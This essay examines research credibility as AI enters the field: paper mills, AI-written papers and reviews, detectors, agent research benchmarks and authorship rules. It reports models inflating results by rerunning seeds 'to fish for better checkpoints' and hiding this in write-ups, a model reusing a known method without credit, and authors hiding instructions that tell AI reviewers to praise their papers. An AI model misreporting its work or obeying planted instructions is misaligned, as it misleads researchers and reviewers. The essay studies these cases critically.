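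Paying for teaching is not wrong in itself, and universities charge far more than $3,325. A beginner may learn a lot from running one careful experiment with an experienced mentor. But Algoverse's students have 12 weeks, and a course built around submitting a paper gives them little reason to spend another two months tuning the baseline, so the paper mainly shows that they completed the course. ICLR's limit of 20 submissions per author would stop one mentor from putting their name on 113 papers, but a company could still divide the papers among several mentors.

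### Work that held up without credentials

Conferences and employers should not ignore people without a doctorate or a known institution. Alec Radford had only a bachelor's degree when he was first author on the papers about OpenAI's first two GPT models. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have no PhD, and some never went to college.

Useful ideas also come from people with no institution behind them. In June 2023 a blogger known only as kaiokendev wanted an open language model to read longer texts. The model numbered each token by its position and had learned from texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so it failed when it met higher numbers. The blogger's solution was to squeeze the new positions into the familiar range:

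new position = old position × 2,048 / 8,192

Token 8,000 then gets the position 2,000, which the model can already handle. The positions are now a quarter of a step apart, and a little extra training helps the model adjust to the smaller spacing. Scientists at Meta had independently found the same method and published it that month, with experiments on much longer texts and a mathematical argument for why squeezing positions works better than adding new ones. They acknowledged the blog post in their paper, which did more than the blogger had to explain why the method works.

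Muon, the optimizer that Keller Jordan announced on a blog, is a similar case, and OpenAI hired him.

These examples are all successes, so they do not show that a typical outsider's work is as good as a typical scientist's. Nobody has counted the independent projects that failed or the mistaken claims that other people wasted time checking. But in both the blogger's case and Jordan's, other people could test the idea quickly without knowing anything about its inventor. Anyone with the open model could change the positions and give it a long text, and anyone with the right chips could test Muon against the previous record.

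Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or a contribution to open-source software at the top of their résumés. An interviewer can learn more by reading the code and asking why the applicant chose a particular baseline than from the title "research scientist". This takes longer than counting papers, so a company with thousands of applicants will be tempted to count papers first.

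## Research done by AI systems, and who is its author

An interviewer who asks why an applicant chose a particular baseline wants to know whether the applicant understands the work. A finished paper used to be some evidence of that, because hardly anyone could design the experiments, write the code and write the paper without learning a good deal about the subject. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can now do all three. A member of the language-model team could give an agent the two-point gain, ask for ablations and a write-up, and submit the paper without reading it.

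### Papers and reviews that AI wrote

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers research on how neural networks work internally, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 for its ICML 2026 edition. Its chairs, though specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. They ran every submission and review through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into passages and estimates the likelihood that AI wrote each one. They asked the people who submitted the highest-scoring abstracts for permission to publish them as examples, and nearly all refused.

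Pangram flagged fewer than a quarter of the passages as AI-written in more than 90 per cent of the papers that the workshop chose as spotlights. Rejected papers had the highest Pangram scores. Either the AI-written papers were worse or reviewers disliked their style, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Single-author papers, which rose from 9 to 24 per cent of submissions in two years, also tended to contain more AI writing.

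Pangram flagged 17 per cent of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received at least one AI-written and one human-written review, and the AI-written reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. Differences in paper quality cannot explain the gap, because both kinds of review covered the same papers. But AI-written reviews may give higher scores to all papers, not just AI-written ones.

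According to ICLR, many submissions to its 2026 conference cited papers that do not exist. This is a typical error of language models, and it is easier to prove than machine-written style. The organisers used a program to extract each submission's references and search for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The program raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each paper with a flagged reference. The organisers desk-rejected the confirmed cases and let authors appeal. An invented reference proves that no author checked it, though the experiments may still be sound.

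The organisers also ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-written. The area chairs then decided whether those reviews were poor. Because detectors make mistakes, ICLR promised during the review period to act against a paper only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim.

### Rejecting papers on a detector's evidence

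The NeurIPS 2026 position track relied much more heavily on a detector. Its rules allowed the use of AI in the research behind a paper, but in the text they allowed it only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that Pangram flagged every passage in 273 of the 969 submissions. By default, Pangram examines passages of 250 to 350 words, so a few AI-written sentences might get a whole page flagged. The chairs therefore repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90 per cent of their passages flagged fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent.

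The chairs also took passages from ten papers published before ChatGPT and had a language model edit or replace them. Pangram never flagged the proofread or copy-edited versions, or those in which AI had written 20 per cent or less, but it flagged passages that AI had written from a one-sentence plan. The chairs then applied these thresholds.

| Share of 100-word passages flagged | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
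|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Reject |
| 80% or more | An author with several single-author papers, at least one above 80%, or with another desk rejection | 79 | Reject |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 | Reject |
| 80–90% | None | 123 | Ask for proof |

The first three groups contain 178 papers in total, or 18.4 per cent of submissions, and the last group contains 12.7 per cent. People in the last group could save their papers by supplying a version history showing that the main ideas were in place before any AI editing.

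The number of mistaken rejections among the 178 depends on how often Pangram flags human writing. NeurIPS cites audits that put this rate below 0.1 per cent, which would mean about one wrong result in 969 papers. In NeurIPS's own, smaller check, none of the 159 papers from a 2022 conference had half or more of its passages flagged. But a detector that wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of papers would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing that test, and would wrongly flag about 18 of the 969 papers.

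Larger audits have not ended the dispute. After the detector Pangram classed several prize-winning stories by writers of colour as AI-written, critics called it biased against African and Caribbean authors and against people who write English as a second language. The linguist Emily Bender argued that perfect results usually point to a faulty test. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, replies that a company can make false alarms very rare by letting its detector miss more AI text. She cites an audit in which Pangram made no false alarms on 15,420 documents by students writing in a second language, and an analysis in which it flagged AI text in only one of 187 books by African authors. A well-known 2023 study that found bias used 91 essays and did not test Pangram.

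The company carried out the largest of these audits itself, on a later version than NeurIPS used. An independent test by the research group Epoch AI also found no false alarms in 495 human-written passages. Pangram caught all 297 AI passages that came from simple prompts, but missed 30 of 297 when the prompt asked for a particular author's style. The evidence suggests that Pangram rarely flags text written without AI. People who disguise their AI text are more likely to escape the rule than those who don't.

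Even a perfect detector of AI text could identify only who wrote the words. Someone may have done every experiment and then asked a model to rewrite a clumsy draft. The NeurIPS chairs concede that such authors often look just like careless ones, but think reviewers should not have to tell them apart. That is a reasonable rule for position papers, where the argument is the contribution, but in a paper on batch normalisation the experiments matter more than who wrote the sentences.

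Hullman wants stricter limits on reviewers too. ICLR's 2027 rules allowed reviewers limited use of AI if they disclosed it, yet about half the reviews of her papers had Pangram scores above 50 per cent. At ICML 2026, watermarks exposed reviewers who had chosen to join a group that banned AI but used it anyway. She would let conferences run validated AI checks of proofs, code and statistics themselves, and leave reviewers to judge whether the work is important. She also praises STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, for requiring authors to submit a video explaining their paper. Authors can rehearse a video, but it tests their understanding more directly than a detector does.

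### Running the experiments

AI systems are best at carrying out experiments that somebody else has designed. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the success rate on this test rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting data unlike a model's training data. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and GPUs for experiments. The original researchers then graded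 the agents' papers by conference standards.

The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable version. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents completed the engineering work, but the grades later showed that the papers were not good.

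### Choosing the next experiment

To separate the choice of experiments from the ability to program them, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, split the work between two agents. The model under test describes an experiment, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then chooses another experiment, and so on until it has used 40 hours on one graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same second agent, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data. Their main measure is

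compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed

for the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably chose more efficiently than the experts, but its lead may be small. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's.

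The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, because the models' speed at reaching an expert's result is improving faster than their ability to surpass it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' solutions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the solutions by people. Among the human solutions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing one and 8 per cent modified a component. The lack of new components may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours on one chip more than a difference between people and models.

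The experts were better at deciding whether a gain was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it would be bad at judging whether the language-model team's two-point gain was luck.

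Every task came with a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance, and no experts tried the harder version. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic test based on real research sessions. At difficult points, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This trend agrees with TasteVal's, although matching a researcher's choice is not the same as making a better one.

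### Judging what matters

The two papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues failed because the agents showed poor research judgement. On the six-point NeurIPS scale, the researchers who knew the questions best gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like the researchers' own but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and it spent just over a third of its model budget. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work.

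The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the same faults recurred. Their sample is very small. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have desk-rejected them regardless of who graded them.

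Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test with a measurable goal. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip hours to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither had encountered the human method or could look it up. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

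Fable 5 and Sol both reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The newer GPT-6 Astra did better, but it evidently already knew the human method and based its solution on it without giving credit. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misreporting in their two projects. Still, a person who signed Fable 5's or Sol's write-up without examining the training runs would have put their name to a false result.

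Testing whether AI can pick a problem worth solving is harder still, because people disagree about that too. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. It estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time, while its best model at the time, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. But before the researchers had discussed their ratings, they agreed with colleagues outside the group only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. A model trained to match their answers might learn one group's taste rather than which research turns out to matter.

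### A quarter of Anthropic's research

These tests seem at odds with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken over that work.

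The ratings follow a scale by Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and scored each from 0 (no automation) to 5. At level 4, called "leading", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No task type reached level 5, but more than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI.

A model can lead a task without having decided that the task was worth doing, so the estimate is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed. The more serious weakness is that Claude supplied both the evidence and the ratings. If it overestimates its own part in the work, a second copy may well make the same mistake. Anthropic could check this by asking staff to independently rate a sample of the tasks they did.

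All these figures also go out of date quickly. The agents that failed in July ran on models that their makers have since replaced. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Who may sign the paper

No common rule on authorship has emerged. ICML 2026 bars language models as authors. ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for everything the model produced. A paper whose research was done entirely by AI still needed a human author "for accountability". Reviewers were equally responsible for reviews they generated with AI. If an author hid instructions in a paper telling AI reviewers to praise it, and a reviewer submitted the resulting praise, ICLR would hold both responsible for collusion.

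Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that when their models produce mathematics, OpenAI signs the papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for people.

ICLR's rule is based on responsibility. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, argues that an author is the person who can answer for a text, even if others helped to produce it. Hullman points out that today's models have no lasting memory, so they struggle to stand by a commitment or revise their beliefs consistently when critics challenge them. They also have no reputation at stake. ICLR can reject a dishonest person's other papers, but it has no comparable way to punish Claude.

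This is a good reason to require a human author, but ICLR's rule does not guarantee a useful one, because someone can accept the blame for a paper without having read it or being able to answer questions about it. Bjerre also asks that people remain able to understand, evaluate and redirect the work. A company that signs a paper can correct or withdraw it, as OpenAI could, but readers also need to know who there can explain it.

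ICLR justifies disclosure partly by the principle that contributors should receive credit for their work. This principle seems to favour naming a model that had the main idea, but it is more useful for preventing people from taking credit they did not earn. Credit matters to people because universities and employers act on it, and that reason does not apply to Claude. If Claude designed the experiments behind a student's paper, an admissions officer ought to know. Naming Claude as an author reveals that it contributed but not what it did, and also advertises Anthropic's product.

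A detailed statement of how AI was used is a better guide to what readers should check most carefully. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require such a statement, and researchers to treat it as an integral part of their work. He opens his essay with his own disclosure that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, look for legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, and wrote all the text himself. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, regards these statements as part of reporting one's scientific method. He read a week's new papers in two areas of mathematics to see which had one, and wrote to authors to remind them of their duty to include it.

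Accurate description is the most practical of the three arguments because it does not require anyone to settle whether a model can be an author. But it depends on authors being honest and well informed. Hullman thinks people treat compulsory disclosure as a suggestion, and the 22 position papers that NeurIPS rejected after a missing or doubtful declaration support her view. Authors also cannot disclose what they don't know, and somebody who published GPT-6 Astra's training method might not have known that it came from an existing paper. Authors would need to keep and read the agent's logs.

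ICLR's organisers also maintain that research serves human understanding. This is a stronger requirement than explaining why a method works, because an explanation that only an AI system could follow would not be enough. Hullman supports a similar position with a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Brandom, who imagines a community whose members acquire true beliefs by reliable means but can give no reasons for any of them. Brandom concludes that they have no knowledge, since without reasons they could not have the idea that a belief is reliable.

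Real researchers are not in that position, because they can check an AI system's proof by computer or time its new optimizer against the old one. Either check gives them a reason to accept a result they don't yet understand. Hullman accepts this for computer-checked results, but worries that people who stop working through the reasons will eventually lose the ability to judge what AI produces. ICLR's claim is therefore too strong as a definition of research, though it is a sensible aim for a conference, where people spend time learning from one another. The company could sell a model that scored two points higher because of a change nobody there understood. If the team then sent ICLR a paper that an agent had written about it, listing a team member as an author would satisfy the conference's rule, but that person should also be able to explain why the baseline was fair.
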